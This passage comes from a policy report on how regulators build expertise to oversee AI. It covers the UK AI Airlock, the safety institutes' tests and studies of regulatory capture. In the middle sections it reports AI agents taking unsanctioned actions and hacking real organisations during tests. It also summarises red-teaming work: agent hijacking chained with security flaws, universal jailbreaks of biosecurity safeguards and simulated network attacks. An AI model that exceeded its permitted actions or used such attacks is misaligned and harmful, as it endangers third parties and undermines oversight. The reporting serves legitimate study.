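
The UK's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), designed its sandbox, the AI Airlock, around its own uncertainties. The sandbox covers software that counts as a medical device. The MHRA says it accepted only products that were likely to benefit patients, were new in some way and posed a regulatory problem that was ready for testing.

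Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports that the MHRA accepted four of 36 applications for the pilot and seven of 51 for the second phase. With only 11 products, staff can look closely at each one, but firms that volunteer for close inspection are probably more careful than average, so the MHRA learns little about how often ordinary products fail.

The second phase of MHRA's AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026. Its purpose, according to the *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, was to work directly with developers to find out how current regulation performs and where it might change. The seven technologies included software that takes clinical notes, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The recommendations included new guidance on plans in which a manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance which software changes the manufacturer can make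 without a new approval. Regulators of AI agents need something similar, because companies update agents often.

Some of this learning came from discussion rather than testing. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a "simulation workshop" in February 2026 that was in fact a roundtable of people with different kinds of expertise. They discussed how to define what a product is for, which matters because a general model can do far more than its maker intends. A roundtable is a good way to find out where a rule is unclear, but it cannot show how a product behaves in real use, such as when a tired nurse uses it on a night shift.

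The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the pilot's tests as a snapshot of the longer validation that companies were doing themselves. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) includes lessons from an independent evaluation but is not formal guidance. The findings have gone to a national commission that advises on how to regulate AI in healthcare, so the knowledge has moved beyond the team that ran the sandbox. It will not affect most manufacturers until the MHRA turns it into guidance or rules.

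The scheme now has funding for several years, and the MHRA opened a version for AI in mental health on 23 November 2026, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*. Longer funding may build the agency's expertise as much as any single test, because the people who learned from the first products can work on the next ones.

### The European Union's sandbox duty

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it to 2 August 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

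The amendment also allows the European Commission's AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies. That priority is a sensible way to help firms that cannot afford many lawyers, but it makes the sandbox less suited to teaching the AI Office about the most capable agents, because the companies that make their underlying models are mostly large. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that the AI Office also gained the power to inspect companies on site. Inspections may teach it more about those models than the sandbox does.

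Small countries may struggle to staff a sandbox. If 27 national authorities each supervise a handful of products, each may see too few to learn much. They could share transcripts, benchmarks and descriptions of failures, so that officials in one country can avoid repeating mistakes made in another.

### Regulators that use AI themselves

Many regulators have more work than their staff can do, which gives them another reason to become familiar with agents. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation oversees about 2,755 banks but carried out about 825 consumer compliance examinations in 2025. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that the FCA regulates about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise roughly 60,000 more businesses for money laundering.

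The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that the agency was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. The AI would draw on a billion rows of data a day, and staff would still exercise judgment. The FCA also plans to use generative AI to speed up authorisations and to sort the information that firms send it.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) shows that regulators are behind the firms they oversee. The University of Cambridge survey covers 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial regulators.

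| | Financial firms | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced use of AI | 40% | 20% |
| Build workflows on outside companies' models | 63% | 65% |
| Use OpenAI's models | 76% | 48% |
| Find it hard to measure the value of their AI | 55% | 63% |

Almost half of the regulators (48%) were only exploring AI or not using it at all. Their most common supervisory use of AI was detecting market misconduct, which 31% had piloted or put into operation. Regulators named a lack of training (48%) and of talent (47%) among the main obstacles. Among firms, 52% were adopting AI agents, although more than half of those were still running pilots.

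The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so the use of agents has probably grown a good deal since. The organisations also reported their own progress, and regulators that care about AI may have been more likely to answer. The gap in general use is probably still real, given its size. But the survey does not show whether regulators that use more AI are better at supervising it.

Experience with agents doesn't explain why traditional banks and insurers were more worried than the industry average about the loss of human oversight. Of these firms, 60% listed it among the main risks, compared with 55% of all firms, yet they use agents less than newer financial technology firms do (45% against 57%). The lower figure for regulators, 42%, is therefore weak evidence that people worry more about losing oversight once they have worked with agents.

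Many regulators also lack basic information about how firms use AI. Only 24% collect such data, and 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026). A questionnaire to firms would cost less than an agent and would help an agency decide which agents its staff most need to understand.

### What users and testers each learn

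People who use an agent every day see how it handles work that wasn't designed as a test, with incomplete files and contradictory instructions. They find out which steps they have stopped checking because the agent is usually right, and what happens when the supplier changes the model. They also have to decide what the agent may do without asking. An official who has given an agent access to a case-management system, and found that it needed wider permissions than expected, will ask better questions of a bank that has done the same.

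A tester can learn how often an agent is wrong, but users mostly cannot, because they rarely know the right answer in advance. In an invented example, an agent screens 10,000 trading alerts a day, of which ten involve real market abuse. It passes nine of the ten to investigators, along with 2% of the harmless alerts, or about 200. The investigators soon discover that most of what they receive is harmless, but they do not see the tenth case. After a year, they could have missed hundreds of cases of abuse and still believe that the agent's only fault was passing on too many harmless alerts.

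A tester who ran known cases of abuse through the same agent would find that it missed about one in ten, and could also try to hijack it through a trader's messages. But the tester would not learn that the investigators, tired of false alarms, had begun closing alerts without reading them.

An agency can combine the two by planting solved cases among the live ones and recording whether the agent passes them to investigators and whether the investigators act on them. It could test its inspectors the same way. The FCA could do this with its market monitoring. The planted cases would need to include recent kinds of abuse, because an agent may recognise older schemes but miss new ones.

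If an AI regulator uses agents that rely on a model from a company it oversees, the company may learn what the regulator looks for, and officials may hesitate to restrict a product their own office needs. The regulator could reduce these risks by running openly available models on its own computers for sensitive work, and by making sure it can switch suppliers. Its staff would also learn from switching how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model and how much from the harness.

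## What the AI safety institutes have shown

Using agents at work gives officials some practice, but a few governments have hired people to test AI models full-time. Britain's effort is probably the most extensive. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, recalls the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind telling him in 2023 that the pace of progress surprised even them. That November he announced the institute now called UK AISI. The United States has a similar body with much less money, and the European Union has one with much more legal power. These bodies are the nearest thing to a trial of hands-on expertise in overseeing AI, though none was set up as an experiment.

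### Engineers in the British government

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, who come from AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

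Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn at most £145,000 a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and that some call the job a "tour of duty". Staff who see the job this way will eventually leave. This turnover has an advantage for the institute, because testing skills go out of date quickly and newcomers bring fresh ones, though most regulators would find it a serious problem. The institute still depends on enough good engineers accepting a large pay cut.

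UK AISI receives £66 million a year and has priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, so it is much less likely than METR to need computing credits from AI companies. It still depends on those companies to share their models, which they do voluntarily and often before release.

### The Mythos tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement.

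The first part of the test used capture-the-flag challenges. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and that Mythos succeeded on such challenges 73% of the time. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens.

A challenge like this tests one skill at a time, while a real attack needs many steps across many machines. So UK AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

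The testers allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit. A tester who had copied the 2.5 million token limit from the 2025 joint exercise would almost certainly have reported much weaker performance.

Mythos failed on a second network, which simulated an industrial control system. UK AISI cautioned that the failure did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because Mythos had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. Someone who saw only the score could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The institute also cautioned that its most alarming result did not show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the simulated networks and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

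A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AI tests* reports that this version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on the 32-step attack. The earlier version's three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more would still appear in roughly one comparison in four. The first success on the industrial network is better evidence of progress, since no model had completed that attack before.

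Few regulators could have produced these results within a week. UK AISI had spent about three years replacing its tests as models became too capable for them, so its test networks were ready when Mythos arrived. Anthropic had already held the model back, so the results did not determine that decision, but they gave outsiders an independent reason to believe that the danger was real.

### The test of ChatGPT Agent

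The best-documented government test of an AI agent on the market took place in July 2025, when the American testing centre now called CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and act on sites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the product was built, and they later attacked the released version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that testers found two new security flaws in an OpenAI agent. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and pose as the user on other websites. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half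 the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

This is good evidence for hands-on work. If the testers had written their report as soon as they found the flaws, it would have described two bugs of no practical importance. They needed experience with ordinary computer security to find the flaws and experience with agents to make them dangerous. They also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search.

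UK AISI worked with OpenAI on the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. From May 2025, UK AISI staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards that work for almost any request. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Each time the testers found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again.

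UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports in this way. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining the monitoring systems. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user doing the same.

Most of these details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the episode as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a statement from CAISI's parent agency, endorses the companies' accounts and refers readers to them. Companies are presumably less willing to publish cases in which they rejected a tester's findings. So the episode shows that skilled officials can find serious faults, but not how often companies act on them.

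### Fixes and release decisions

In both parts of the OpenAI work, the testers got faults fixed, but there is no sign that they delayed a release. CAISI found its two flaws in a product already in use, and OpenAI says it deliberately did not tie UK AISI's work to any one launch. The same was true in the spring of 2026, when UK AISI's staff bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. Xander Davies, who leads that team, told The New York Times that when companies receive such findings, "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

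UK AISI may have influenced release decisions in private. It says its access lets it support companies' safety-related decisions, but it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a method for getting weapons advice out of a model, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting how often a company released a model against the institute's advice.

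UK AISI has no regulatory power, so a company can ignore its findings or stop sharing its models. Accounts differ on how much its staff know about how models are made. The New York Times reports that they receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute says companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Those details would help a tester. For example, if a developer has trained a model on tasks like those in a test, a high score may reflect practice more than general ability.

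Voluntary access can also narrow after something goes wrong. UK AISI reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in its testing accident of July 2026, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The institute discovered the problem on 28 July, told OpenAI on 3 August, and planned to ask METR for an independent review. Irregular, a private testing company, had a similar accident in the same period. It had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The invented name of a practice target happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into the real site.

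OpenAI (2026) responded by reviewing how it works with outside testers, including how it assesses their requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. The review is reasonable after two accidents in one week, but it also means that a company will decide how realistic a government's tests of its products are allowed to be.

### The American centre

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year. UK AISI gets £66 million a year, or about $88 million, which is nearly nine times as much. People sometimes compare the American budget with the £360 million that the British government has committed to UK AISI, but that sum must cover several years.

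Congress may increase the funding. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

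CAISSI makes up for some of what it lacks by working with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds AI tests for companies and governments, published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership it began with the centre in 2025. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the experience and capacity to build the test. Experts selected the questions, and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

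Scale ran about 30 models on the benchmark. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use for a question. Scale's head of policy said that Scale could easily build such tests in any other field, and that the government must analyse the results and make the decisions. This division of labour is sensible if CAISSI's staff can tell a good question from a bad one, because otherwise they can't know what the models' scores mean.

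Scale could publish its results while CAISSI was publishing none. In June 2026 White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. The centre could still test models and share its findings within government. The order invites companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

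The pause had not ended by early November, and it hurts testers as well as the public. CAISSI has learned from transcripts posted by other testers, but nobody can learn from the centre's work or correct its mistakes without seeing it.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce Department official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. By November it had not named one, and the head of NIST was still running the centre as well as his own agency.

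Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Critics fear that political staff will change or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Technical skill offers little protection against political interference, because officials who can't publish a finding have no easy way to show that someone has overruled it.

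### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows where it got its technical advice. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, had found that users could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The next evening the government imposed strict export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, and Anthropic took both models offline. They returned on 1 July.

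So the first technical judgment came from another company. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that it had to deal with the issue. It is unclear whether it ran them before the controls, but only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, so any earlier testing must have been brief.

To judge how serious Amazon's warning was, officials needed to know whether competing models had the same weakness. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that those models did. Part of the answer had been public since May, when The New York Times reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. An official who knew that would have asked whether Mythos and Fable were any easier to jailbreak than other models.

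The government still had an argument for treating Anthropic differently. Mythos had done better than any other model in UK AISI's simulated attacks in April, and the same jailbreak does more harm on a model that is better at hacking. Weighing that argument means comparing how easily each model can be jailbroken and what it can do afterwards. A standing team of testers with access to several models could make a rough comparison within days.

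Experienced testers had a part in how the dispute ended. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency said the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. The agency heads then gave their approval one by one.

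The account of the testers' role comes from a single unnamed official, and CAISSI was not allowed to publish its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra changes made the models much safer or only gave the agencies a reason to end an embarrassing dispute. One person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable, but an administration official said the company had released it knowing that a jailbreak was possible.

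In 2025 CAISI could only report the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and hope that OpenAI would fix them. In June 2026 its objections helped keep two models offline until their maker had done more work. The centre's technical skill had probably not changed much in the meantime, but its parent agency, the Commerce Department, could now keep the models off the market. This power came from export law and did not become a regular procedure. In September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, and by November the administration had not said how it would check that they were doing it.

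### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but a much smaller team of testers. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but for the first year the office could only engage with them informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and test models itself. The Commission can now also restrict access to a model and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

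Reports differ on how many people at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most had a technical background. Her reply, quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, leaves unclear whether she meant most of the 40 or most of the 140. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models wanted 100 people in the safety unit. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

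Pay makes hiring harder. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compared base pay for technical roles:

| Employer | Base pay, in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior technical roles | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI, senior technical roles | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR, technical roles | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe, senior technical experts | 241,000–422,000 |

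The figures leave out allowances, tax and company shares, so they are only a rough guide to take-home pay. Still, UK AISI has managed to hire despite paying far less than the companies, and the AI Office pays even less. Gardhouse and colleagues also blame slow recruitment and pressure to balance staff numbers across member states. They could not find out how the office would get the computing power for serious tests.

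Enforcing the EU's rules takes more expert judgment than enforcing most others. Under the code of practice, companies choose the tests and safeguards they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art" and are asked to justify their choices. If a company tests its agent with a weak harness and calls the method state of the art, only someone familiar with better harnesses can object. More rigid rules would be easier for lawyers to enforce but would soon be out of date.

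### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The office faced a difficult case almost immediately. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and on 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog". Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies when its new powers took effect.

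On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Makers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their additional duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Mätzler found the requests harder to answer than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

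*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies on 1 September. If that number is right, the safety unit has little more than one person for each company's reply. Virkkunen said that the requests did not cover every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). A small team can write demanding questions, but checking the answers takes much longer, especially if the team has to rerun a company's tests.

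The Commission also spoke more firmly on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The publicly known actions so far are requests, talks and this investigation, with no fine or recall.

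More engineers might not have changed that. The AI Act generally exempts testing that companies do before they release a model, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes the case as a murky area for enforcement. Lawyers must decide whether the law covers what the agents did. If it does, engineers will need to establish whether OpenAI took adequate measures against losing control of the agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the enforcement as "not on the level" he would like, but four months is a short time to judge a new regulator.

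### Separating skill from money, access and power

| | Technical staff | Access to models | Legal power | Main results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 | Voluntary | None | Independent evidence on Mythos; faults fixed |
| CAISSI | A small team with $10 million a year | Voluntary | None of its own | Faults fixed; objections that helped delay Anthropic's return |
| EU AI Office | Most of a safety unit of about 40, on one reading | Compulsory since August 2026 | Fines, restriction and recall | Information requests and an investigation |

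The table seems to show that staff find faults through practical skill and that companies act on them because of legal power. The detailed evidence gives this some support. CAISSI's staff would not have turned two harmless-looking bugs into a working attack without experience, and Anthropic would probably not have kept its models offline for nearly three weeks if a testing centre had only asked it to.

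But we can't tell from three organisations how much each factor contributes, because they differ in nearly everything. UK AISI has the most testers, the most money and the earliest access. The AI Office has fewer testers, and for most of its existence it had no power to demand access to a model. It has found fewer faults than UK AISI since August, as we would expect given these disadvantages, so the difference tells us little about the value of its staff. CAISI has shown skill on a small budget, but we can't know what it has found since June.

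Access is the hardest factor to interpret. In the months before its powers took effect, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Mythos, which Anthropic had given to UK AISI in April. One explanation is that companies share models with people who know how to test them and keep them secure. In that case, a regulator that hires skilled engineers should get better access. The other explanation is that companies are more open with testers who can't fine them. OpenAI gave UK AISI models without guardrails and the reasoning of its own safety monitors, and it may be slower to offer these to a body that could use them as evidence against it. By June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. This fits either explanation, because ENISA has security expertise and does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models.

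If companies give testers access because the testers are skilled, it makes sense to put testers and enforcers in one agency. If companies do so because the testers have no power to enforce rules, the testers could see less after a merger, although a legal right to demand the same material might make up for the loss. The next year should provide some evidence. The AI Office can now insist on access, so it could ask for everything that OpenAI gave UK AISI in 2025 and compare what it receives with the list that OpenAI published.

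## Whether expertise from industry brings capture

Many of the people who test AI models for governments used to work for AI companies, and some could go back for several times the pay. A regulator that hires them gains practical skill quickly but also runs a greater risk of regulatory capture, in which it ends up serving those companies.

### Three routes to capture

The oldest explanation of capture is material interest. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly to their advantage. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler in arguing against new laws for each new technology. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers £1 each and brings one company £10 million. The company will hire lobbyists, but hardly any customers will write a letter to object. The company can also offer officials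 jobs. It may prefer strict rules to lax ones, because a compulsory test that costs millions to pass, for example, would protect large AI companies from small competitors.

Officials can also depend on the firm's information. Von Knebel explains that a company can overwhelm a regulator with complex material or share only the evidence that suits it. An official with no wish to help the company may then reach the decision the company wanted, because the official has no other information. NASA's engineers had no stake in Toyota, but they still relied on wrong information about the memory in its cars.

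The legal scholar James Kwak described a third route, cultural capture, in his work on the regulators who oversaw finance before the 2008 crisis. Officials come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that they are serving the public. Kwak thought this happened because people are more easily persuaded by those they see as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those they know personally. Cultural capture is hard to prove because an official who agrees with the industry may be right.

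Hiring from industry probably makes the second route less likely and the other two more likely. A former OpenAI engineer knows which logs an AI company could keep and is hard to mislead about them. But the engineer may also own shares, hope to return, and have friends on the team under investigation.

An agency can avoid some of these ties by training its own staff to test agents. But as those staff get better at testing, AI companies will want to hire them, so they will still have the prospect of an industry job. Choosing staff who understand engineers' work but cannot do it doesn't avoid the problem either. Harry Collins acquired that kind of understanding by spending years among physicists, which is also how people make friends and pick up a group's assumptions. The choice between practical and conversational expertise therefore matters less for capture than one might expect.

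### Two predictions about the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. Officials who want a job in the industry may go easy on possible employers, or they may be tough to show their skill. Which they do should depend on whether employers are paying for expertise or for favours and connections.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, tested both predictions on 336 trial lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. The details below come from a draft, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014). By the time the researchers stopped collecting data in 2011, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC.

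The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but did not differ on the other two measures. The pattern was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

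If ability alone explained why some lawyers both win bigger cases and get better jobs, those who left for firms with no SEC practice should have been tough as well. deHaan and colleagues did not find this. They did find some signs of favour-seeking among lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, and in cases where the defending firm employed more former SEC lawyers. Connections presumably matter most in those situations.

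A smaller test in the draft is more relevant to hiring AI engineers. It covers lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms, using 195 lawyer-case pairings. Their results did not differ systematically from their colleagues'. This is mildly reassuring, although a lawyer who used to defend companies in general has weaker ties to the accused than an engineer who helped build the product.

The study's main gap is that it covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. An official could favour a company earlier and less visibly by letting an investigation lapse, and the SEC does not release data on lapsed investigations. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, from the government watchdog POGO, objects that this kind of measurement may miss the revolving door's subtle effects. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

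### Patent examiners

The evidence of favouritism is much stronger for patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many leave the US patent office for the law firms that file applications, and some roughly double their pay by moving. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

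Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The smaller figure comes from comparing how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm, so neither a lenient examiner nor a firm with unusually good applications can explain it. Examiners also could not easily choose a favourite firm's strongest applications, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group.

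An examiner might still have favoured a firm because they liked its work, and joined it for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that might have hired the examiner but never did. Examiners were about five percentage points more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left the patent office also granted more patents to firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to take jobs, but examiners who stayed did not. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all three results.

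The quality of decisions suffered too. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker. Examiners would produce the same figures without striking any deal if they merely avoided annoying a possible employer.

### Bank regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of current and former American banking regulators and compared job moves with the number of severe enforcement orders each agency issued in each state. When an agency was strict, slightly more of its officials left for the private sector, and its hiring from the private sector rose by considerably more. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer of them should have left at those times.

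Lucca and colleagues think the results fit a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which officials learn complicated rules and private employers then pay for that knowledge. This would create a different problem, because officials would benefit from needlessly complicated rules. Staff who write tests for AI agents could have the same incentive if former agency staff were the only people who understood how to pass them.

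The researchers call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". Totals for a state can't show whether one examiner protected one bank. People also have a simpler reason to leave when enforcement is strict, since banks in trouble need staff who can get them out of it.

### Why the results differ

| Officials | What the researchers could see | Could they see how officials treated a future employer? | Result |
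|---|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyers | Results of cases after charges | Only indirectly | Mostly tougher |
| Patent examiners | Each decision on an application | Yes | More lenient |
| Bank regulators | Job moves and enforcement orders by agency and state | No | More departures when enforcement was strict |

The three studies disagree partly because they measured different things. An official can be tough on average and still favour one firm. Only the patent study could detect this directly, and it found favouritism.

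The jobs of SEC lawyers and patent examiners also differ. An SEC lawyer's opponent is a company accused of fraud, but the lawyer's future employer is usually a law firm that may have nothing to do with the case, so the lawyer can impress the firm by winning. A patent examiner who is tough on a future employer makes that employer's own work harder. Examiners also make a great many decisions, and the supervisors who must approve them are often too busy to check them properly.

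AI testers resemble the patent examiners in that the companies whose models they test are also the most likely to hire them. In other ways they are closer to the SEC lawyers. They handle a few prominent cases, and a tester who finds a serious flaw gains a reputation that AI companies value. Testers probably have good reason to find flaws but less reason to insist that a flaw should delay a release. None of these studies tests that distinction, but it suggests separating testing from release decisions, so that people who hope to work for a developer don't decide whether its product goes on sale.

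### What companies gain from former inspectors

The three studies look at officials before they leave, but another concern is what they take with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American companies, and large audit firms have hired many of its staff. *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera, 2022) examines what the firms gained from these hires.

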